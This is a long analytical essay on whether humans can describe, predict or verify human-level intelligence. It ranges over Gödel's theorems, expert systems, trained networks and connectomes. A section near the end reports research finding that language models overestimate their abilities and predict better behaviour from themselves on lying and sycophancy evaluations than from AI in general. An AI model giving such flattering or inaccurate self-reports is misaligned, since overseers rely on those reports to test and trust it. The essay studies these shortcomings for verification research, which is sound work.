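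The conclusion might be true even without the regress. An agent has finitely many processes, so if awareness never runs in a circle, at least one process must go unobserved. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether circles are possible, such as two processes that are each aware of the other. The proof treats such a pair as one larger process that cannot be aware of itself, but it's not obvious what the agent would then be missing. Either way, the theorem is about what an agent can observe in itself, and a second agent could still observe the processes the first one misses.

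### What one brain can store

A system that can in principle hold its own description still needs room for it. The stored text takes up about half of the self-printing program, and a brain has no comparable space set aside for a list of its own connections. Common estimates give the human brain about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections. Recording which two neurons a connection joins takes about ten bytes, so the bare list would fill about a million gigabytes. Nobody could memorise that much, but it would fit on fifty large hard disks. A complete description would also include the strength of every connection and much else, so it would need more disks.

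Paper helps because a person can write down the result of one step and forget it while working on the next, so they never need to keep the whole problem in mind. Computers can store far more than paper and can also search a description or run it as a simulation. Other people add memory too, and as outside observers they can make forecasts about a person that the person could not reliably make alone.

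These aids don't remove the limits that Breuer and Wolpert proved. A brain together with its disks is a larger system, and the disks don't automatically describe themselves. The LessWrong poster had the same problem with the co-brain. Humanity with all its computers is still part of the universe, so it can't tell all the universe's states apart. But the argument from the limits of self-knowledge is about describing human intelligence, which only requires the disks to describe a brain.

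The self-printing program and von Neumann's machine disprove premise 2, that no system can hold a complete description of itself. Complete self-prediction is impossible in principle, so premise 2 would be true if "description" were replaced with "prediction". But premise 3 would then have to be that building or verifying a machine with human-level intelligence requires people to predict everything they themselves will do, and neither task seems to require that. Someone who checks a machine is trying to predict the machine, and the diagonal argument applies only if the machine can find out the forecast and act on it.

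## Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

People who argue that the mind cannot fully know itself often cite the incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorems use a diagonal argument, like the one about the program that defeats its own forecast, to show that there are limits to what a formal system can prove, including what it can prove about itself. Applying them to people requires assuming that a mathematician is a formal system, which may not be true.

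### The two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Gödel's theorems apply to every formal system that includes it:

- **First incompleteness theorem:** if the system is consistent, there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. (The logician J. B. Rosser later strengthened Gödel's result to this form.)
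- **Second incompleteness theorem:** if the system is consistent, it cannot prove the statement of arithmetic that expresses its own consistency.

Arithmetic can express consistency because Gödel gave every statement and proof a code number. "This system is consistent" becomes a claim that no number of a certain kind exists. It is also equivalent to the claim that a program searching the system's theorems for two that contradict each other will never stop.

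For a system S, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Gödel constructed a statement, G, that means "S cannot prove G".
2. Suppose S proves G. S can check any particular proof, so it can also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so S is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. This is what G means, so G is true.
4. S can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it can prove "if S is consistent, then G".
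5. If S could also prove that it is consistent, it could put the two together and prove G, which step 3 rules out.

People often overlook step 4. The system can prove that G follows from its own consistency, and it lacks only a proof that it is consistent. By similar reasoning, Peano arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The limit also depends on which system is doing the proving because, as with forecasts, an outsider can do what the system itself cannot. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but set theory cannot prove its own consistency.

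### Gödel's either/or

Gödel discussed what this means for the human mind in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society. If no program could list all the statements that human mathematicians could ever prove, then the mind can do something that no machine can. If some program could list them, then they are the theorems of some formal system S. Assuming that mathematicians never make mistakes, S is consistent, but mathematicians can never prove that it is.

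Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve. Both could be true. On the second possibility, Charlesworth points out that a computer given a program that simulates the mind could write out a particular statement that the mind cannot prove.

Popular accounts sometimes keep only half of this conclusion. In *The Mind Is More Than A Machine*, Azarian quotes a short version of Gödel's either/or, then says it is "clear" that Gödel was right to think the mind is more than a machine. Gödel leaned towards that view but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

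Neither half says that people cannot describe a brain, since the problems that the mind might be unable to solve are about numbers.

### Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf

The philosopher John Lucas argued in a 1961 paper that the theorem does show that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose popularised a similar argument from 1989 onwards. In outline:

1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove.
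2. The machine's results are the theorems of some formal system S, which has its own statement G.
3. The machine cannot prove G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the machine does not match the mathematician after all, and the same goes for any other machine.

The problem is step 4, because the mathematician can see that G is true only if she knows that S is consistent. Otherwise she knows only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but its axioms are short and familiar. A system that captured everything a person could prove might be enormous and unreadable, and she might have no way to tell whether it contained a contradiction.

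In a 1994 passage that Azarian quotes, Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure", where "sound" means that the procedure proves only truths. This conclusion allows that they use a sound procedure without knowing that it is sound. In the next sentence, Penrose drops "knowably" and concludes that mathematical understanding can't be reduced to calculation at all.

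In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) tried to avoid some of the logical difficulties by arguing directly about Turing machines. His argument still depends on what he calls a "weak soundness hypothesis". The latest listed version, from January 2020, is an empty file, so he may have withdrawn the paper.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf gave the best-known reply in 1967, arguing that the theorem is compatible with a person being a machine, as long as she cannot establish which machine she is. If she could prove that a particular program captured all her mathematical reasoning and that everything it proved was true, she could also prove that the program was consistent. But the program cannot prove its own consistency, so it would not capture all her reasoning.

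This limits self-knowledge and is probably the best support that Gödel's theorem gives to premise 2, but it's narrower than the premise. The woman could read a complete listing of her program and compare its answers with hers for years. If that evidence convinced her that the program was hers, she would have to become less certain that she never makes mistakes, which most people could do. The limit also doesn't stop a colleague from establishing which program she is.

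### Mathematicians make mistakes

All of these arguments treat the mathematician as someone who reasons by fixed rules and never contradicts herself. Gödel's theorem requires both assumptions. Without consistency, it no longer limits what a standard formal system can prove, because a single contradiction lets the system prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Suppose the system proves both "A" and "not A". From "A" it can derive "A or 0 = 1", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. "Not A" then rules out the first part, which leaves 0 = 1. The same steps work for any other statement in place of 0 = 1.

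People contradict themselves without going on to prove that 0 = 1. Charlesworth takes this as evidence that the theorem does not apply to human thinking even approximately. He draws a comparison with chess, where the rules guarantee that no two pieces occupy the same square after a legal move, but not that players never make mistakes.

He gives many examples of human error. In experiments on estimating large numbers, about a third of participants were off by roughly 30,000%. Experts also make mistakes. Two mathematicians published proofs of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) in 1879 and 1880, and others took more than a decade to show that each proof was wrong. Turing, Einstein and Gödel himself all made errors in their research.

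The assumption about fixed rules is also doubtful. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues found evidence that people reason mainly by imagining possible situations rather than by applying rules of logic to sentences. People also can't follow every proof that a formal system allows. Peano arithmetic, for example, has theorems whose shortest proofs are far too long for anybody to read.

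Even mathematicians' careful, considered work can be inconsistent. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system of logic that Gottlob Frege had spent years building, and Charlesworth reports that at least four other leading mathematicians proposed inconsistent systems in the early twentieth century. This weakens one possible defence of Lucas, which is that mistakes are noise and the theorem applies to what mathematicians would conclude after correcting them. An idealised mathematician might avoid inconsistency, but then the conclusion would be about that idealised person, and it's not clear why it should carry over to real ones.

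Turing had made much the same point about machines in 1947. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible.

### Charlesworth's theorem for people who make mistakes

Charlesworth wanted a limit that would hold for fallible people. He proved that either no program accurately simulates an entity or there is a question the entity can't answer correctly. A single true statement isn't enough to prove this, because someone who makes mistakes might answer "true" to everything and would then be right about every true statement.

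Charlesworth instead asks the person to choose between two opposite statements about the same program. Suppose a program P accurately simulates the person's answers. A programmer can use P to write a program D that does the following:

1. Obtain its own text, and use it to write the question "Does D eventually stop, or does it run forever?"
2. Run P on that question to find out what the person would answer.
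3. If the answer is that D stops, run forever. If it is anything else, stop.

Both available answers are wrong. If the person never answers, P may never finish, in which case D runs forever and the person still has not given the correct answer. None of this depends on whether the person is consistent or how they reach their answer.

The gap is very small. The theorem applies only to the person's first answer, so they may still think again and get it right. Charlesworth notes that someone with this blind spot might correctly answer "true" if asked about the true statement on its own. The question would also be impractical, because it contains the whole of P. If P were as long as a list of the brain's connections, about a million gigabytes, reading it at twenty characters a second would take over a million years.

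When Charlesworth applies the theorem to groups of people, he counts the computers they use as part of the group. He concludes that such a group "could not master an understanding of" an AI system that accurately simulates the group. "Master" is a demanding word here, since one wrong answer is enough to fail. The theorem rules out a correct first answer from the group to one particular question about a program built from the AI.

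It does not prevent the group from building the AI, having its complete code or explaining how each part works. The group could also prove that the AI meets a specification, unless the specification depended on that one question.

The theorem also doesn't cover an AI that performs as well as the group but answers some questions differently. A machine can have human-level intelligence without copying anyone's answers. If a programmer built D from such an AI, D would make the AI's answer wrong, but the group might give a different and correct one.

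The theorem's other possibility is that no program can accurately simulate people. Even then, a program could do the same tasks in a different way.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A more recent result is about AI directly, and it involves checking as well as understanding. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, later published at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, for instance by outputting "don't know", and they define the properties as follows:

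- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- **Trusted:** everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. Their reason could be a proof, a long record of tests, or both.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

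One of their tasks is to decide whether a program always stops. Call the AI system A, and suppose for simplicity that A always gives a response and doesn't use randomness. The problem that defeats it is a short program:

1. Ask A whether this program always stops.
2. If A answers yes, run forever.
3. If A gives any other response, stop.

If A answers yes, the program runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so the program stops. Answering no would also be wrong, so A has to abstain. But anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops. Humans can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

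The full proof drops the simplifying assumptions. Its program takes a supposed record of A's working as input and checks whether every step is valid, instead of running A itself. The result therefore holds even if A sometimes runs forever, and also for systems that use randomness.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another. In a time-limited version, the program stops if A answers that it won't stop within, say, a trillion steps. If A gives that answer early, the program stops in time and A is wrong. A therefore has to abstain or keep working for almost a trillion steps, but someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time.

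Letting the system give probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the system always finishes, and any probability it gives that a program will stop is within 0.25 of the true probability. Then there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. The same kind of limit applies to systems that check whether other programs will enter harmful states.

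This theorem is valid, but it depends on an unusual definition of human-level reasoning. To qualify, a system has to solve every problem that any human can provably solve, including problems built out of the system itself. Under this definition, an AI can also lose human-level reasoning without changing. Perhaps nobody can prove that the short program stops until someone trusts A. Once someone does, a human has a proof and A fails the definition, even though only people's willingness to assume that A is trustworthy has changed.

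A can produce the argument, since it could output "if I am accurate, this program stops" in reply to another question. It can't answer yes to this question because doing so would make the answer false.

### Would the same construction catch a human?

The argument would also apply to a person who never made mistakes. Suppose a mathematician, Alice, is always right or abstains, and her colleague Bob trusts her completely. An engineer builds a machine that phones Alice and asks whether the machine will eventually stop. If she says yes, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either answer would be wrong, so Alice abstains and the machine stops. Because Bob trusts Alice, he knew it would stop. He could answer a question that she couldn't, so by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition she doesn't have human-level reasoning.

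Strictly, the theorem covers Alice only if a program can simulate her, because A has to be part of a program, but the telephone version works either way. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

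Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is prone to error, and they don't claim that people reason better than AI in general. The theorem doesn't apply to real people because they are sometimes wrong, and so are not accurate in its sense. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that was sometimes wrong. Retraining A to handle the troublesome program would not be enough, because the retrained system would have a troublesome program of its own.

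Having an AI always answer, rather than sometimes abstain, doesn't seem to help. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, 2024) considers an AI that always answers and treats differently worded versions of the same question alike, and concludes that there are problems in basic arithmetic on which any such AI will be wrong infinitely often.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem implies that nobody can verify that an AI with human-level reasoning, as the theorem defines it, never gives a wrong answer about any program. If people correctly established this, they would trust the AI, and it then could not have human-level reasoning. This limit doesn't depend on how well people understand their own minds, and most users would require much less than infallibility about every possible program. They might settle for an AI that is right about the programs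 they actually use, and the theorem doesn't rule out checking that.

### A claim that no system can derive its own limits

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a September preprint, defends something close to premise 2. It claims that every finite, consistent system with enough arithmetic has at least one theorem it cannot produce by itself, the theorem asserting the system's own limits. Buono applies this to AI, security software and legal systems. On this view, an AI can understand a statement of its limits if somebody supplies one, but it cannot originate one, so a chatbot that tells a user it has limitations is only passing on what people have told it.

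Peano arithmetic is a counterexample to the claim in this general form. It can prove a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A program that worked through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic would eventually print this theorem, using only the axioms and rules.

Buono could reply that the theorem is conditional on consistency. Peano arithmetic indeed can't prove outright that there is something it cannot prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But human mathematicians also prove the theorem under that condition, and those who go on to assert that arithmetic is consistent rely on something else, such as set theory.

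Buono's attempt to show more than this has several problems. In one part of the proof, Buono argues that a system able to prove facts about its own limits would need to contain a representation of itself, which would create an infinite hierarchy of levels. This is Hayek's regress again, and it need not arise, because a program can print its own code without one.

In another part of the proof, Buono argues that a system can't discover that some symbol is missing from all of its rules. To do so, it would have to list its rules, note the symbol each one starts with and look for a symbol that isn't among them. Buono holds that the rules can't do this because they act on terms and not on themselves. But a program with access to its own text can do this with an ordinary search, and Buono assumes elsewhere in the proof that the system can encode its own rules as numbers.

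The preprint also states that a computer can always decide whether a system can derive a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. Such a list will eventually include a derivation if one exists, but if none has appeared so far, the list doesn't show whether one will appear later. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no program can decide for every statement whether Peano arithmetic can derive it.

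Even if the claim were correct, it wouldn't support the argument that people can't verify AI. Buono accepts that people are subject to the same limit, and holds that an observer outside a system can identify limits the system itself cannot. People who check a machine are outside observers in this sense.

### Hofstadter's car engines

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced many readers to Gödel's theorem in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that applying the theorem to other subjects could be suggestive, as long as people said in advance that they meant it as a metaphor. But he wrote that he saw "no Goedelian obstacle" to eventually understanding our minds (quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*).

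Hofstadter thought it reasonable to want to know how brains work in general, as people know how car engines work. This is close to what Hayek called an explanation of the principle. Hofstadter thought it far more ambitious to try to work out everything about one particular brain, especially one's own. He could not see how Gödel's theorem, even on the sloppiest reading, affected whether the general kind of understanding was feasible.

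The detailed project may well be impractical, but not because of Gödel's theorem. Someone who records a brain's connections is collecting measurements and doesn't have to prove them from a fixed set of axioms.

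## Expert systems and the knowledge experts could not state

Gödel's theorem does not limit how much of a human skill people can write down in practice. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to write down much of experts' skill by building expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules obtained from experts.

The best-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Accounts of its size range from about 450 to 600 rules, probably because the group kept adding to it. Under one rule, an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, tested negative on a standard staining test and grew without oxygen. Each rule had a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. When two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, MYCIN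 combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

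The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. The result is good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists at this task, but not that it performed better.

The raters often disagreed about the right treatment, so nobody could have checked MYCIN against an agreed written standard. Yu and colleagues instead measured it against human performance, which didn't require anyone to describe how a good doctor thinks.

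### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting the knowledge out of the expert was the slow part of building an expert system. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore called this a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". They described two systems engineers had built by interviewing an expert and putting the answers into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge. PUFF, a related program that interpreted lung tests, had only 55 rules at one stage. No medical textbook recorded these rules, and engineers had to work intensively with a lung specialist to extract them.

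A single interview was never enough. The engineers turned an expert's answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and showed the expert the mistakes. The expert then suggested a correction, which could cause new mistakes elsewhere. According to the course notes *Advanced Information Systems*, it was hard to find which of MYCIN's rules had caused an error, so its developers added a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors find and amend faulty rules.

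MYCIN's builders reviewed these problems in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their 1984 book. Much of the medical knowledge was "soft", meaning it rested on judgement and experience, and experts strongly disagreed about how to formulate it. The builders wanted separate figures for how likely each infection was and how much harm it would cause if untreated. The experts were unwilling or unable to be that precise, so one number per rule had to cover both. The builders concluded that nobody could guarantee the rules were correct or complete, and that this was not the experts' fault.

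MYCIN worked anyway, partly because its rules overlapped. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so the program could often reach the right conclusion when a rule or a test result was missing. MYCIN's builders tried to write the skill down and produced an incomplete description, but the program still matched the specialists, which is evidence against premise 3.

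But MYCIN covered one narrow field. Its builders thought their method suited problems with a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary, and most of what people do every day is not like that. If writing down human skills were the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence, the bottleneck would be a serious practical obstacle.

### Why experts could not say more

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already suggested a reason for the bottleneck. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by having witnesses choose from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses could communicate much of what they knew about a face this way, but still couldn't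 explain how they matched the pictures to their memory.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about why they do things, even when they answer confidently. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 12% of the shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. Position clearly affected their choices, but nobody mentioned it when asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

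Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In other studies they found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They suggested that people explain themselves with the same general theories they use to explain others.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that researchers discover the effect in such experiments by comparing many people, information that no single participant has, since each sees only one arrangement. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have influenced the choice indirectly. Suppose a shopper compares the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems at least as good as the one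 before. She will tend to choose a pair on the right, but her stated reason, that this pair seemed better, could accurately report her judgement.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately if they speak while working on a task, and that many errors come from asking them for reasons afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's general conclusion was probably too strong, but even Ericsson and Simon's account covers only what a person is attending to at the time, which leaves out much of a practised skill.

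These results support a modest version of the self-knowledge limits argument, that people can't fully describe their own skills through introspection. But an outsider may still be able to describe them. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting shoppers' choices, so the shoppers didn't need to be aware of it.

### Building without describing the skill

A trained network removes the need for anyone to state the skill. Suppose engineers want a program that recognises the faces of a few hundred people. They collect photographs, label each with the right name, and write a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training then goes roughly like this:

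1. The program takes a photograph and gives each name a probability.
2. It calculates an error from the probability *p* that it gave the right name. A common choice is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5.
3. It works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
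4. It repeats this with other photographs, often millions of times.

Engineers building a face-recognition system specify the objective (a low error), the learning procedure and the data set. They don't write down what distinguishes one face from another, because the procedure searches for weights that meet the objective. The people who label the photographs only have to recognise the faces, which Polanyi said people can do without being able to explain how.

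Language models, the trained networks behind chatbots, start with the same method. The data set is text people have written, and the objective is to predict the next word, so the text supplies the labels. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

The finished weights are in a sense a complete description of the skill, as a defender of premise 3 could argue. But they describe the network, not a human, and the builders didn't need them to start, because the building process produced them.

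Evolution also produced human intelligence without a description of it, through variation and selection. This shows that the method can work, but it took billions of years, so it doesn't show that people could use it in a reasonable time. Parents don't need a description either, but they rely on the instructions in a child's genome. Trained networks are better evidence against premise 3 because people build them from scratch, in months.

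Training a system without a description makes it harder to check. A low average error on photographs does not guarantee that the system meets a requirement such as "never identify an innocent person as a suspect". When MYCIN gave bad advice, its builders could at least read the rule behind it, but a trained network has no such rules to read.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The strongest case that building does need a description comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argued that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

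1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that can predict it.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

They called a system complex if its behaviour depends on much more than its last few states and doesn't settle into stable averages that a model could use. They compared building a human-level AI to building a perpetual motion machine, and held that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow. Their argument would therefore apply equally to an alien engineer, since it doesn't depend on brains being unable to understand themselves.

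The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objecting that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that current mathematics can't fully model complex systems. Perpetual motion conflicts with known laws of physics, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Landgrebe and Smith gave no comparable proof. They relied on the failure of existing methods and on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman. Rapaport also pointed out that a textbook on complex systems that they cited rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

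His other main objection was that a perfect model is unnecessary. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so a machine could do the same and still fall within the range of human intelligence. He also argued, quoting the computer scientist Edward Fredkin ("We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly"), that the machine would only need to produce similar results, not reproduce the brain's internal steps.

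This objection seems right, and it is the most important one because it removes step 1. Step 2 is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith argued that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its results diverge exponentially from reality. But a simulated storm can behave like a storm even though it diverges from any real one, and a machine can likewise hold a conversation without predicting what a particular person would have said next.

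Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to converse properly. That argument now looks weak, because language models hold long and varied conversations. They could still reply that conversing well isn't enough for human-level intelligence, but that is a different claim from saying that machines can't converse well.

Parts of Rapaport's reply are also out of date. He thought language models only appeared to make plans, and engineers would need to combine them with hand-written systems. By 2025, researchers were testing models on software problems that required dozens of steps.

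### Asking a model about itself

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that expert systems like MYCIN often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. People can ask a language model what it can do, which would be a very easy way to verify it if the answers were reliable.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task, then separately had it try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

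Barkan and colleagues also offered the models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. They chose tasks that a model had an even chance of solving. A model with perfect foresight would have made 50 cents per contract on average. Some models became more selective after failing and earned more, but all of them still predicted a success rate above 50%.

Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks they would carry out by typing commands into a computer. On one set of tasks, the best-calibrated model overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the worst by 38. On a harder set, the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

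Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about behaviour instead of ability. They used nine evaluations, which covered things like lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees. For each one, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way across different situations, and compared this with the model's own predictions. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 would mean that they tracked the measured rates perfectly and 0 that they didn't track them at all:

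| What Blandfort and Pawar used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
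| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have answered from a general theory of how AI systems behave, with no detectable advantage from being the system in question. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson said about people. The models also predicted better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general. When a high rate was harmful, their predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower.

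Some evidence suggests that models can detect changes in their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by altering the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then added the pattern to a model's activations while asking whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the change and named the right word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

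*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two other models with 821 concepts. The more successful one, a Qwen model, reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the injection's location in the network, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is, and make up the rest. They compared this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

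Even the detection may be less specific than it appears. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four models often reported an injection in these trials too. The wording of the question also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that under some prompts a model's responses carried information about whether researchers had injected a concept, and which one.

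For now, a model's account of itself is weak evidence about what it can do or will do. The errors in these experiments are much larger than the small error that formal limits on self-prediction make unavoidable, so they probably come from how developers train the models. A checker could still use a model's answers to decide what to test first. Because the errors tend to make the model look better than it is, an admission of weakness probably deserves more weight than a claim of ability or good behaviour.

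Better training might make self-reports more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data. But the training also made the models worse at refusing requests. Blandfort and Pawar had a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

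## Complete wiring diagrams of a fly brain and a language model

If people and language models both give poor accounts of how they do things, researchers can look inside them instead. Neuroscientists have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly with the help of electron microscopes, trained neural networks and an online community of volunteers and specialists. AI developers start with an advantage because they already have every weight of the models they train. In both cases, researchers have found it much easier to get the description than to use it to explain how the system works.

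### How researchers map a brain

Making a connectome takes four main steps:

1. Researchers harden the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair.
2. They photograph the slices with an electron microscope, because ordinary light is too coarse to show the finest branches of neurons.
3. A trained network follows each neuron from slice to slice, and other software marks the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another.
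4. People check the result on a screen and correct the software's mistakes.

The first connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, came out in 1986 after a decade of work. Its makers had hoped to automate the tracing, but the computers of the early 1970s were far too weak. Instead, they circled neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers, as the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. By 2021, another team had mapped eight worms in two years. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, count this as a forty-fold speedup.

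Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of a fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of 139,255 neurons made from those images. Research groups around the world corrected the map for the neurons they were interested in, and then teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the remaining corrections with help from citizen scientists. The corrections took about 33 person-years.

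Two more fly maps followed in 2026. One, from June, joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps both parts in a male. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

In mice, researchers have mapped only a piece of the brain, but they also recorded its activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in 2025, describes a cubic millimetre of tissue in which they recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue. So far people have corrected the map for only a subset of its neurons.

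| What researchers mapped | Published | Size | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm nervous system | 1986 | about 300 neurons | about 10,000 |
| Female fruit fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | over 200,000 cells | about 500 million |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 neurons | millions |
| Human brain (no map yet) | – | about 86 billion neurons | about 100 trillion |

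A human brain has roughly 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly brain. If each neuron needed as much manual correction as in the fly map, a human map would take about 20 million person-years, or two centuries for a workforce of 100,000. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which Jain and Lichtman estimate is a millionth of the brain, filled 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of the whole brain would fill about 70 million large hard disks, while the list of connections alone would need about fifty.

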